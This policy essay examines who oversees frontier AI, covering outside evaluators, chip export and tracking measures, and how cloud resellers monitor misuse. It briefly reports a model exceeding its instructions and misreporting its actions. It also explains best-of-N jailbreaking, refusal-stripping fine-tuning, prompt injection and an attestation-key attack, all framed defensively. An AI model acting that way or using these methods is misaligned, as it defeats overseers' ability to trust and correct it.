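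Two outside evaluators, US CAISI and UK AISI, have found problems that OpenAI then fixed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer. An attacker could have combined them to take control of the agent's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI helped the company strengthen its safeguards against biological misuse.

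But the labs agreed to this testing voluntarily. The British institute is not a regulator, does not certify models as safe, and cannot block a release. It needs the labs' cooperation to test unreleased models, so it might lose access to the next one if it publishes a very critical report. Because the government funds the institute, a minister who wants AI investment can also change its priorities or cut its budget.

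Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. No other state had passed such a requirement, though the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys similar ideas from states, Congress, the White House and industry. The main advantage over the voluntary programmes is that a lab cannot cancel the audit after a bad year. If labs choose and pay their auditors, as companies do with accountants, they could still favour lenient ones. And since a lab may release several models between audits, the auditor will often be examining decisions that have already affected customers for months.

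### Independence and power over a release

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who may publish | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Both agree it; OpenAI decides on further access | Transluce, after redactions, but nothing about internal-only models | No, but its full report goes to a board committee that can |
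| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | Both agree it, and Apollo considers it too narrow | Apollo, after redactions | No |
| METR at Anthropic | METR has traditionally refused fees from labs; Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | METR, within the access it receives | METR, after some redactions | No |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Both companies invest | Both agree it | No settled standard for reporting | No |
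| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | The institute, within the access the lab allows | The institute, with confidential details withheld | No |

For outside evaluators, money is probably a smaller problem than access. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, yet OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides which documents they see, and will choose whether to invite them back on better terms. An evaluator that depends on a lab for future access has some reason to soften its criticism, even if the lab doesn't pay it. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after an unflattering report. A lab could also agree to several years of access in advance. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter, while OpenAI's first pilots run for six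 weeks to four months.

None of these evaluators can block a model's release, so they depend on persuading someone who can. Anthropic was free to ignore Apollo's advice about the early version of Claude Opus 4. METR's criticism of the February 2026 Risk Report came too late to affect a release, since Anthropic was already selling the model. A veto would give an evaluator more influence, but it would also make a small private organisation responsible for a decision worth billions of dollars, and labs would probably respond by choosing more agreeable evaluators. It might be better to require a lab to wait for the evaluator's report and answer it in writing before releasing the model.

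Dissenting staff could also take their concerns to embedded assessors, who understand the technology and already work inside the lab. At present, however, an OpenAI employee who has not been approved in advance cannot have a substantive conversation with Apollo without the company knowing, and SB 53 does not list outside assessors among the people to whom staff can make protected reports. California could add them to the list, and labs could let staff speak to them privately without waiting for a new law.

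## What chip makers and hardware suppliers are responsible for

A chip supplier could in principle prevent a model from being trained, whereas none of the outside evaluators at OpenAI or Anthropic can stop one. US law requires chip makers to check who is buying their chips and where the chips go, but not whether the models that customers train are safe.

### Why chips are a possible point of control

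In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that computing is easier to govern than data or algorithms because chips, unlike trained models, can't be copied. Large clusters are easy to detect, suppliers can refuse a buyer, regulators can count chips, and very few companies make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require.

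Training a frontier model also takes a great many chips for a long time:

days = total operations / (chips × useful operations per second per chip × 86,400)

Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, can do about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations (additions or multiplications) a second at a precision that labs often use for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so each chip in a large run might achieve only 40% of that rate, or 3.96 × 10¹⁴. At this rate, 25,000 chips need about 117 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations, the size above which California's SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model. The newer B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, would achieve about 9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the same 40%.

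| Chips | Operations in the run | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 10²⁶ | 8 years |
| 25,000 H100s | 10²⁶ | 117 days |
| 25,000 B200s | 10²⁶ | 51 days |
| 200,000 H100s | 5 × 10²⁶ | 73 days |
| 100,000 B200s | 5 × 10²⁶ | 64 days |

The last two rows use the research group Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Labs rarely publish these figures, and the largest runs of 2026 are probably bigger.

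At roughly $30,000 each, 25,000 H100 chips cost about $750 million, and with their servers and cooling they draw about 35 megawatts, so a buyer on that scale is easy to notice. A supplier could keep a newcomer out of frontier training by refusing such orders, since a buyer who collected 1,000 chips on the black market would need eight years to complete the same training run as 25,000 chips.

Refusing orders has much less effect on a lab that already has its chips, which will work for years. It also does little to contain a finished model, because a single server may be enough to run a stolen copy. As training methods improve, reaching a given level of ability takes fewer operations, so any fixed limit on computing gradually permits more dangerous models.

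### What a supplier can see

A chip maker knows who placed an order, how many chips it shipped and to what address. This information is incomplete because Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers, whose customers may resell them. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) relays a Reuters report that US authorities hid location trackers in selected shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers. Their use of trackers suggests that the paperwork did not reliably show where the chips ended up.

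The chip maker knows far less about the work the chips do. A cluster training a model to read medical scans and a cluster training one to write malware both mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and both draw a lot of power. The supplier doesn't see the training data, the scoring or the results of capability evaluations. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model exceeded its instructions and misreported what it had done. Neither fault would have appeared in hardware logs, so somebody had to give the model tasks and read its answers to find them.

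Google is a partial exception, since it designs chips and trains models on them. Its executives can learn what its TPUs are doing and how Gemini behaves, but they learn about Gemini's behavior from Google DeepMind's researchers, not from the chips.

### Four technical measures

Several proposals would have the chips themselves supply more information, or obey more rules.

Location verification is the most advanced of them. A trusted "landmark" server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip adds at most 100 km to the chip's possible distance from the server. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 12 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,200 km away and cannot be in mainland China, since even Hainan island is nearly 2,000 km from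 Singapore. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot make it arrive sooner. The smuggler's best attack is probably to extract the key and use it to sign replies from another machine near the server.

The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes similar software from Nvidia, which is optional and uses a chip's own security features to indicate which country the chip is in. When Tom's Hardware published *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, Nvidia had shown the location feature only in confidence. The company says the product is for data-centre operators to monitor the health and inventory of their chips. A smuggler would not choose to install it, so the software helps enforcement only if someone makes it compulsory. The loss of privacy is modest for a commercial data centre, whose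 address is rarely secret, but serious for a military one or for any network kept off the internet.

With usage metering, each chip would keep a signed count of the work it has done and perhaps of the chips it was connected to. Inspectors could add up the counts to check whether a lab had done a larger training run than it declared. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips also save occasional fingerprints of a model's weights during training. The lab would later give inspectors a record of the training, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to check that the fingerprints matched. Operators already measure how busy their chips are, but tamper-resistant metering for regulators is still at the research stage. The records would be commercially sensitive because rivals could learn from them when a lab was training and on what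 scale. Inspectors also couldn't tell from a count alone whether a lab was training a new model or serving customers with an old one, and collecting enough detail to tell would make the scheme more intrusive.

Attested workloads build on confidential computing, which Nvidia has offered since the H100. The chip processes data in a protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. It also signs a report on its firmware and settings, which a customer can check before sending confidential data. A more ambitious version would let a lab prove to an outsider that a cluster was running an approved program, such as a model with its misuse classifiers switched on, without revealing the weights. This version comes closest to what safety researchers care about. Reports on single machines are already in commercial use, but nobody can yet use such reports to prove what thousands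 of chips did over months of training.

Attestation is also weaker against a machine's owner than against a remote hacker. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing under $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. They also used the keys to undermine Nvidia's confidential computing. A lab that wanted to deceive an inspector would have the physical access this attack requires.

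Remote disabling would shut a chip down on command, or if its licence was not regularly renewed. Rep. Bill Foster, a Democrat and former chip designer, originally wanted to require both tracking and a way to keep unlicensed chips from booting, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The idea is technically plausible, since phones can already be locked remotely, but Nvidia says none of its GPUs can be remotely disabled. Remote disabling carries the highest security risk of the four. Anyone who stole the signing key for a shutdown command could switch off data centres around the world, and if licences had to be renewed, a failure at the licensing authority could shut them down by accident. Disabling chips would also come too late if a model's weights had already been copied elsewhere.

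### Nvidia's objections and the replies

Nvidia's August 2025 post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in way to disable a chip is a flaw that hackers will eventually find, and that it creates a single point of failure in machines such as medical scanners and air-traffic systems. It cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government's access undermined users' confidence. Nvidia does not object to monitoring software that the customer knows about and controls.

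When Nvidia wrote this, China's cyber regulator had just summoned the company over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked and shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Foreign customers have a good reason to buy from another supplier if they believe that Washington can turn off their computers.

Those who favour hardware measures reply that a mechanism doesn't have to be secret or give anyone access to a user's data. Aarne, Fist and Withers argued this in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The Clipper comparison is a weak argument against location verification, because a timed reply reveals roughly where a chip is and nothing about what it is processing. The objection about medical scanners is also weak if the rules cover only data-centre chips, as those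 now before Congress do. Nvidia's objection to remote disabling is much stronger, because the danger comes from the intended function, and better engineering can reduce but not eliminate it.

The industry has been less consistent about whether tracking is possible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking proposals "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so this is only Foster's account, though it is consistent with the software Nvidia has developed.

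### Export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which advanced chips need an export licence. Its rules turn partly on a chip's total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × length in bits of the numbers processed

Nvidia's H100 and H200 both peak at 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives each a TPP of 15,824. The B200's TPP is about 36,000.

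In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell H200-class chips to China. BIS had presumed it would deny such applications, but it now considers them case by case if the TPP is below 21,000 and the memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must certify that:

- American customers will not wait longer for their chips because of the sale
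- shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers
- the recipient will screen its own users to prevent unauthorised remote access
- an independent US laboratory will test samples from every shipment

The exporter must also list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. These duties require exporters to investigate a customer, but they concern its identity, its security and the American supply of chips, so a Chinese lab gets no credit for excellent safety tests.

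BIS then tightened the rules on indirect access. In May, it confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence wherever they are (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). Since 19 November, exporters have also needed a licence to supply foreign data centres that rent significant amounts of computing to such companies. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires chip exporters, foundries and data centres to look into customers' direct and indirect owners. It exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. It also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies headquartered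 in the US are excluded if the exporter reports the transactions.

The November rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models, so it does depend on what the chips are used for. But under the rule, all such training counts as a threat because of who is doing it, and American labs face no comparable condition.

Nvidia has gone further than the law requires by stopping sales of AI chips to China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported the move on 18 November and quoted Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, on how national security affects the market. Nvidia was under heavy political pressure at the time, so this is poor evidence that it would give up sales over a safety concern.

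### The chip-security bills

Congress is close to adding its own duties. By 9 December, the House's final version of the annual defence bill included three export-control measures. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass them within days. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act deals with chip-making equipment. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of showing that they have not been diverted.

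A scandal at Nvidia helped the bills advance. Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, resigned in November but had returned by early December, when senators asked him whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China. They were also examining his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. US officials allege that the former executive is a Chinese spy. Prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed took part in smuggling, and the company has denied wrongdoing. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) connects the November rule to the scandal.

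The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). In June, Huizenga filed a version for the defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported data-centre chips. Inspections, statements by a reliable company that it still controls its chips, and timed location checks would all qualify. Commerce could also keep a register of each exported chip's location and user.

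Huizenga's text rules out much of what Nvidia fears. It does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area) or physical changes to chips for tracking. It also does not apply to chips inside the United States, where American labs do much of their training. Foster wants to go further and plans a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect.

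Some supporters of chip security think the act is too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, compared the committee's version with the original of May 2025 and found that the main deadline had grown from 180 days to a year. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years. She also points out that inspections are optional and only "periodic", which could give a smuggler time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. The text became looser again between March and June. The committee's version required the final rule to make companies report chips that fail their checks, while Huizenga's only allows it to.

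### What chip makers do by choice

Nvidia makes chips but also trains models, and it has published a *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* for its models. Staff consider a model's abilities, its intended use and how independently it can act, then match the protections to the risk. The document covers Nvidia's own models, as a lab's would, and doesn't commit Nvidia to assess what OpenAI or xAI trains on its hardware.

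The company also gives away safety software. NeMo Guardrails lets developers add checks to a model's inputs and outputs, and garak, an open-source scanner that Nvidia supports, tries known attacks on a model and records which succeed. Both are useful to small firms that cannot afford a red team, but frontier labs usually have better tools of their own.

Confidential computing probably matters more to the frontier labs, because it can protect a model's weights from a dishonest employee at the cloud company that hosts them. A lab that rents its machines can't prevent such theft alone. The hardware supplier is clearly responsible for making the protection work and fixing flaws quickly, and nobody else can take over that responsibility. But Nvidia doesn't require buyers of its chips to use any of these tools.

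### Sellers who are also investors

Chip makers benefit when labs train more and larger models. Nvidia also invests in its customers. It has a stake in OpenAI, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. In October 2025, AMD instead gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, in stages that depend partly on how many AMD chips OpenAI deploys. OpenAI can therefore get more shares by buying more chips, and a slowdown would put some of those shares at risk.

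Chip makers have a much stronger conflict of interest over the pace of the whole industry than over any particular model. A delay to a single release costs a chip maker very little, since the lab has already bought or rented the chips and will use them for something else. An agreement among all the labs to train more slowly would cost much more, by reducing future orders and probably the value of Nvidia's stakes.

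Some safety work increases demand for chips. OpenAI's monitoring of its agents needs a lot of extra computing, and automated safety research runs on the same chips as other AI work. Chip makers can sincerely support these measures while opposing limits on how much computing their customers buy. A catastrophe could also destroy their market, but everyone else would share that loss, whereas chip makers bear the loss of an order alone.

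Nvidia's lobbying fits this pattern. The Business Times reported that in 2025 Nvidia, with the White House's backing, led the effort to remove another export measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defence bill. Nvidia had respectable arguments about American competitiveness, but its record is a reason to doubt that chip makers will volunteer to restrain their customers.

### Whether a safety finding can reach a supplier

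A safety researcher who believes a lab is about to train or release something dangerous has no formal way to warn the company that made the chips. SB 53 does not protect reports to suppliers, and a researcher who called Nvidia would probably break a confidentiality agreement. Nvidia has no published procedure for receiving such a warning, and it would struggle to judge one because it has not seen the model or the tests.

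Even a supplier that believed the warning could do little about chips it had already sold. It could refuse the next order, but might then be sued for breach of contract. If it had invested in several labs, it would also have trouble proving that it had not cut one off to help another. The researcher can report to a federal authority, but that doesn't solve the problem, because BIS's chip rules govern exports and the Chip Security Act would not cover chips in American data centres.

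The one exception is flaws in the supplier's own products. Nvidia's security team accepts vulnerability reports from anyone, so a researcher who saw a model break out through a fault in a GPU's driver could report the fault and expect Nvidia to fix it. The lab would still decide what to do about the model.

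## What cloud companies and product firms are responsible for

Cloud companies and product firms have more chances than chip makers to notice and stop harm, because they deal with the people who use a model and chip makers rarely do. Their duties depend on what they sell. A cloud company that rents machines to a lab only has to check the lab, while one that resells the lab's finished model has many customers and may have to monitor how they use it. A product firm decides what the model is for, what it can access and who may use it.

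### Renting machines to a lab

When Amazon rents machines to Anthropic for training, Amazon checks who is paying, keeps the machines running and guards the building. Anthropic chooses what runs on them, keeps the logs and responds if a model misbehaves. Cloud companies have long divided security with their customers in roughly this way. AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* distinguishes security "of the cloud", which AWS (Amazon's cloud business) handles, from security "in the cloud", where the customer's duties depend on the service it buys.

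Amazon, Google and Microsoft could each refuse to rent machines for a very large training run until the lab had shown them its safety tests. None has announced such a condition. Imposing one would raise the same suspicion of favouritism as a chip supplier's refusal, and the cloud company would lose rent if the lab said no. Cloud companies are more useful in an emergency, because they can cut off machines or network connections within minutes if the lab asks.

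### Reselling the finished model

Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform let a company use Claude, GPT and other models through its existing cloud account. The platforms differ in who watches for misuse, and Bedrock's rules changed at least twice in 2026.

According to the April version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the monitoring was fully automatic. Nobody read customers' prompts or the model's answers, AWS did not store them, and labs received at most anonymised statistics from the classifiers. When Claude Fable 5 arrived in June, customers who wanted it on Bedrock had to let AWS send their prompts and the answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported. The security analysts at Securosis wrote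 that AWS had broken its deal with regulated and European companies, which used Bedrock because the labs never saw their data. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reported that Microsoft also objected and that Anthropic could keep flagged material for up to two years.

Anthropic had a good reason for wanting the data. Some attacks are invisible in any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt and hopes that one gets through. If each variation works with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n works is

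1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Reviewing a month of traffic together shows one person trying the same thing 300 times. This pattern is missed when a system checks each request separately and keeps no record, because each question is only slightly odd and the model refuses nearly all of them.

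AWS has since taken over the reviewing. According to the current version of its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days and scans it automatically, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. Anthropic receives none of this traffic. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic. Moving the reviewing to AWS calmed the privacy dispute, but Anthropic's staff, who know Claude best, no longer see how Bedrock's customers are attacking it.

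Google logs all use of what it calls Advanced AI, a category that includes Claude Fable and OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* explains that Google and the lab that developed the model both scan these logs with automated tools, and that Google's employees may read flagged prompts, question the customer and end its access. Customers who use Claude Fable 5 must also share the data with Anthropic.

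On Microsoft's platform, the company that monitors a customer's traffic depends on the model, so two teams at the same customer can be monitored by different firms. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models. It filters requests as they arrive, samples suspicious ones and has employees review some of them, and it promises that OpenAI gets neither the prompts nor the answers. Anthropic operates the Claude service even when Claude runs on Microsoft's machines, and Anthropic's safety systems flag content for Anthropic to review, according to its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. For Claude, Microsoft handles login, access controls and billing.

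Anthropic is now giving customers part of the work of monitoring for misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that lets customers keep the 30 days of data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software looks for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials and alerts the customer's staff, so no one at Anthropic has to read anything. The Stack noted that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before.

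A bank's security team can tell a planned security test from a real attack much faster than a stranger at Anthropic could. But relying on the customer assumes that the customer is honest and that somebody there reads the alerts. An attacker using stolen accounts at five companies might also trigger one weak alert at each, and those alerts are probably harder to connect when each company holds its own logs.

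| Service | Who screens customers | Who runs misuse classifiers | Who can read the logs | Who can cut off access | Who handles an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines rented to a lab | The cloud checks the lab | The lab | The lab | The cloud can stop the machines | The cloud for the machines, the lab for the model |
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | AWS | AWS, alongside Anthropic's live classifiers | AWS staff, if flagged | AWS | AWS questions the customer |
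| OpenAI models on Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft staff, if flagged | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Claude on Foundry | Microsoft, plus Anthropic for restricted models | Anthropic | Anthropic, if flagged | Either company | Anthropic for the model, Microsoft for the account |
| Claude Fable or GPT on Google | Google, plus the lab for restricted models | Google and the lab | Google staff, if flagged; Anthropic for Fable 5 | Google | Google questions the customer |
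| A product built on any of these | The product firm checks its users | Whatever the firm adds | The firm, if it keeps logs | The firm can block a user or withdraw the product | The firm usually hears first |

### How closely a cloud checks its customers

For most models, a customer needs little more than an account and a way to pay. Microsoft makes the models it sells available to every Azure customer by default, and asks for a registration form only for restricted models or changes to the protections. A company deploying Claude on Foundry for the first time picks its industry from a list and accepts the terms. At Google, an administrator agrees to the Advanced AI rules once for each project.

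The labs screen customers thoroughly only for their most dangerous models. Only partners that Anthropic has approved can use Claude Mythos, on any cloud. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the policies for its strongest models "follow the model", so a customer can't avoid them by buying from a different reseller. This rule is sensible because clouds could otherwise compete by offering the laxest terms.

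Even careful screening covers only the company that signs up. AWS makes its customers responsible for what their users type and what the model produces in response. A cloud company may know that a software firm pays its bills, but it doesn't know who the firm's users are. Anthropic also reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from legitimate businesses.

### A hospital assistant gives a dangerous answer

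Suppose a hospital buys a drug-information assistant from a software firm, which built it on a lab's model and pays for the model through a cloud company. A nurse asks how often a patient with arthritis should take methotrexate. The assistant answers "daily", but the right answer is once a week, and taking it daily can kill. The firm's search tool had given the model a cancer protocol, in which short daily courses are normal, and the firm had instructed the model to keep its answers brief and leave out caveats.

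The software firm had the best chance of preventing this because it chose the documents and wrote the instructions. It could have tested the assistant on drugs with well-known dosing traps, or passed every dose through the dose-checking software that hospitals already use. The hospital could have required a pharmacist to confirm doses of high-risk drugs. The lab could have trained the model to detect a mismatch between an arthritis patient and a cancer protocol, and might have tested for similar mistakes, but it had never seen this search tool or these instructions.

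The cloud company could have done the least. Its misuse classifiers are designed to detect people who are trying to cause harm, and a nurse's polite question shows no such intent. AWS sells optional guardrails that detect invented statements and, by its own figures, block up to 88% of harmful content. But the software firm would have had to turn them on, and a check that compares the answer with the source document would have passed this answer, because the document did recommend daily doses.

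The mistake can be hard to notice. A nurse or pharmacist who knows the drug would catch it at once, but otherwise the patient falls ill some days later, and the doctors may blame the disease. Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant makes a mistake this serious once in 10,000 dosing questions, and the hospital asks 50 a day. The hospital will see one about every 200 days and could easily take it for a fluke. Across 200 such hospitals, the assistant will make about one such mistake a day, so the software firm that serves them would soon see a pattern if the hospitals reported their cases and it pooled the reports.

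The firm also needs to know what the assistant was asked and what it answered. On Google's platform, a customer's own record of requests and responses is off by default, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Anthropic recommends that Foundry customers keep at least a rolling 30 days of logs. If the firm keeps no logs and has also arranged for the cloud company to store nothing, nobody can reconstruct the conversation.

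The hospital could switch the assistant off within minutes, and the software firm could probably correct the search tool the same day. The cloud company could suspend the firm's access, but it would first have to learn that something was wrong, and the suspension would also remove the assistant's thousands of correct answers. Correcting the search tool doesn't require the lab. If the fault lay in the model, for example because it confused two drugs with similar names, the firm could only work around the problem, while the lab could fix it for every product built on the model. But a nurse's complaint might have to pass through the hospital, the software firm and the cloud company before it reached the lab's safety researchers, and any of the three could close the support ticket without passing it on. Who would owe the patient compensation is a separate question of law and contract.

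### Where safeguards get lost

Some customers, such as law firms and hospitals, have good reasons for wanting no record of their prompts, which may contain privileged documents or patient files. Under zero data retention, the cloud stores neither the prompt nor the answer. Live classifiers still run, but nobody can look back over a month of requests to find an attack spread across them.

The labs increasingly decide who gets this setting for their strongest models. OpenAI approves requests from Google's customers, and Anthropic controls eligibility for Claude on Bedrock, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Anthropic has nonetheless offered the setting to eligible customers of Fable 5 and its successors until its new safeguards are ready, which on Bedrock means until 31 December 2026. It has a commercial reason to be flexible, because a bank that finds one model's monitoring unacceptable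 may choose a model with less monitoring. InfoQ (2026) quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, forbids using Claude through Foundry because of how Anthropic handles the data.

Microsoft lets some customers who have a Microsoft account team or are in an eligible programme turn off human review of their use of OpenAI's models, and acknowledges that detection may then be less accurate. By default, Google exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from human review of Gemini prompts. Both companies therefore look least closely at their largest customers. These customers are unlikely to be criminals, but they have the most users and passwords that could be stolen.

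Fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a model further on its own examples, can remove protections that the lab built in. Qi and colleagues undid the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Harmless training data also weakened the refusals, though less. In response, Microsoft tests fine-tuned models for harmful answers before customers can deploy them, and AWS may run its classifiers on them. These checks would probably catch a model that had started explaining how to make explosives, but they would likely miss a hospital model that had become overconfident about drug doses.

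A product firm can also add tools that the lab never tested with the model. If the firm lets the hospital's assistant change prescriptions instead of only answering questions, a mistake goes straight into the record without a nurse checking it first. Tools also expose the model to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. The lab can train a model to resist such instructions, but only the product firm can decide that a drug-information assistant shouldn't be able to send email. Someone who steals a firm's passwords can also remove the protections the firm has set up. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* describes a monitoring service that can raise an alarm when somebody logs in from a new location and removes a customer's guardrails.

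A company loses more oversight when a third party hosts an open-weight model it trained. The company receives no logs and cannot suspend users. It can publish a better version, but hosts may not adopt it. The host has nearly all the control a lab would have, but may employ no safety researchers.

Large clouds generally monitor open-weight models less closely than the leading closed ones. Google Cloud leaves prompt logging off by default for the open models it hosts. AWS exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from the storage it applies to most other OpenAI models. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* says that each model's licence sets the terms of use for the catalogue models Microsoft hosts, and that Microsoft does not share prompts with the model's maker. Lighter monitoring is partly reasonable because gpt-oss is much less capable than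 Astra, but it will matter more as open-weight models improve. A host can still add its own filters and turn abusers away, but an abuser can then go to a less careful host, or rent a server and run the model alone.

### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board meant to prevent disagreements over deployment. It was supposed to approve important releases of OpenAI's models, including those in Microsoft's products. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in late 2022, using an unreleased version of GPT-4, without the board's approval. He said the board later learned of the tests and did nothing to stop the wider release.

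Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4. After investigating further, it confirmed that it had shown a small number of users some results from an early version of the model, and that the board had not reviewed this beforehand. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that nobody had told OpenAI's directors either. One of them heard about it from an employee in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

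The test is not known to have hurt anyone, and companies often try out software on small groups. But this was one of the first times anyone outside the two companies had used GPT-4, and the safety board's questions would have been easiest to answer during a small trial. When Microsoft launched the new Bing publicly in February 2023, the chatbot insulted and threatened some users in long conversations. Microsoft fixed much of the problem within days by limiting each conversation to five exchanges, which did not require OpenAI to retrain the model.

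Microsoft had the product, the users and a copy of the model. The safety board relied on Microsoft to report tests and couldn't block one it didn't know about. A lab that wants to influence how a partner uses its model needs some technical control over access as well as a seat on a committee. Anthropic has that control on Foundry, where it runs Claude itself.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, by contrast, the lab was trying to restrict a customer that wanted fewer limits. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

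In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, citing the later court opinion. Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the term, which it refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

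Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violated fundamental rights. Hegseth argued that a model with too many restrictions might shut down in the middle of an operation. This is a fair worry about any safeguard that can stop a model mid-task, especially when soldiers rely on the model. It applies less well to a contract that bans two uses, since the Pentagon could have avoided both and used Claude for everything else. However, if it is unclear which weapons count as autonomous, a general might not want a supplier to decide.

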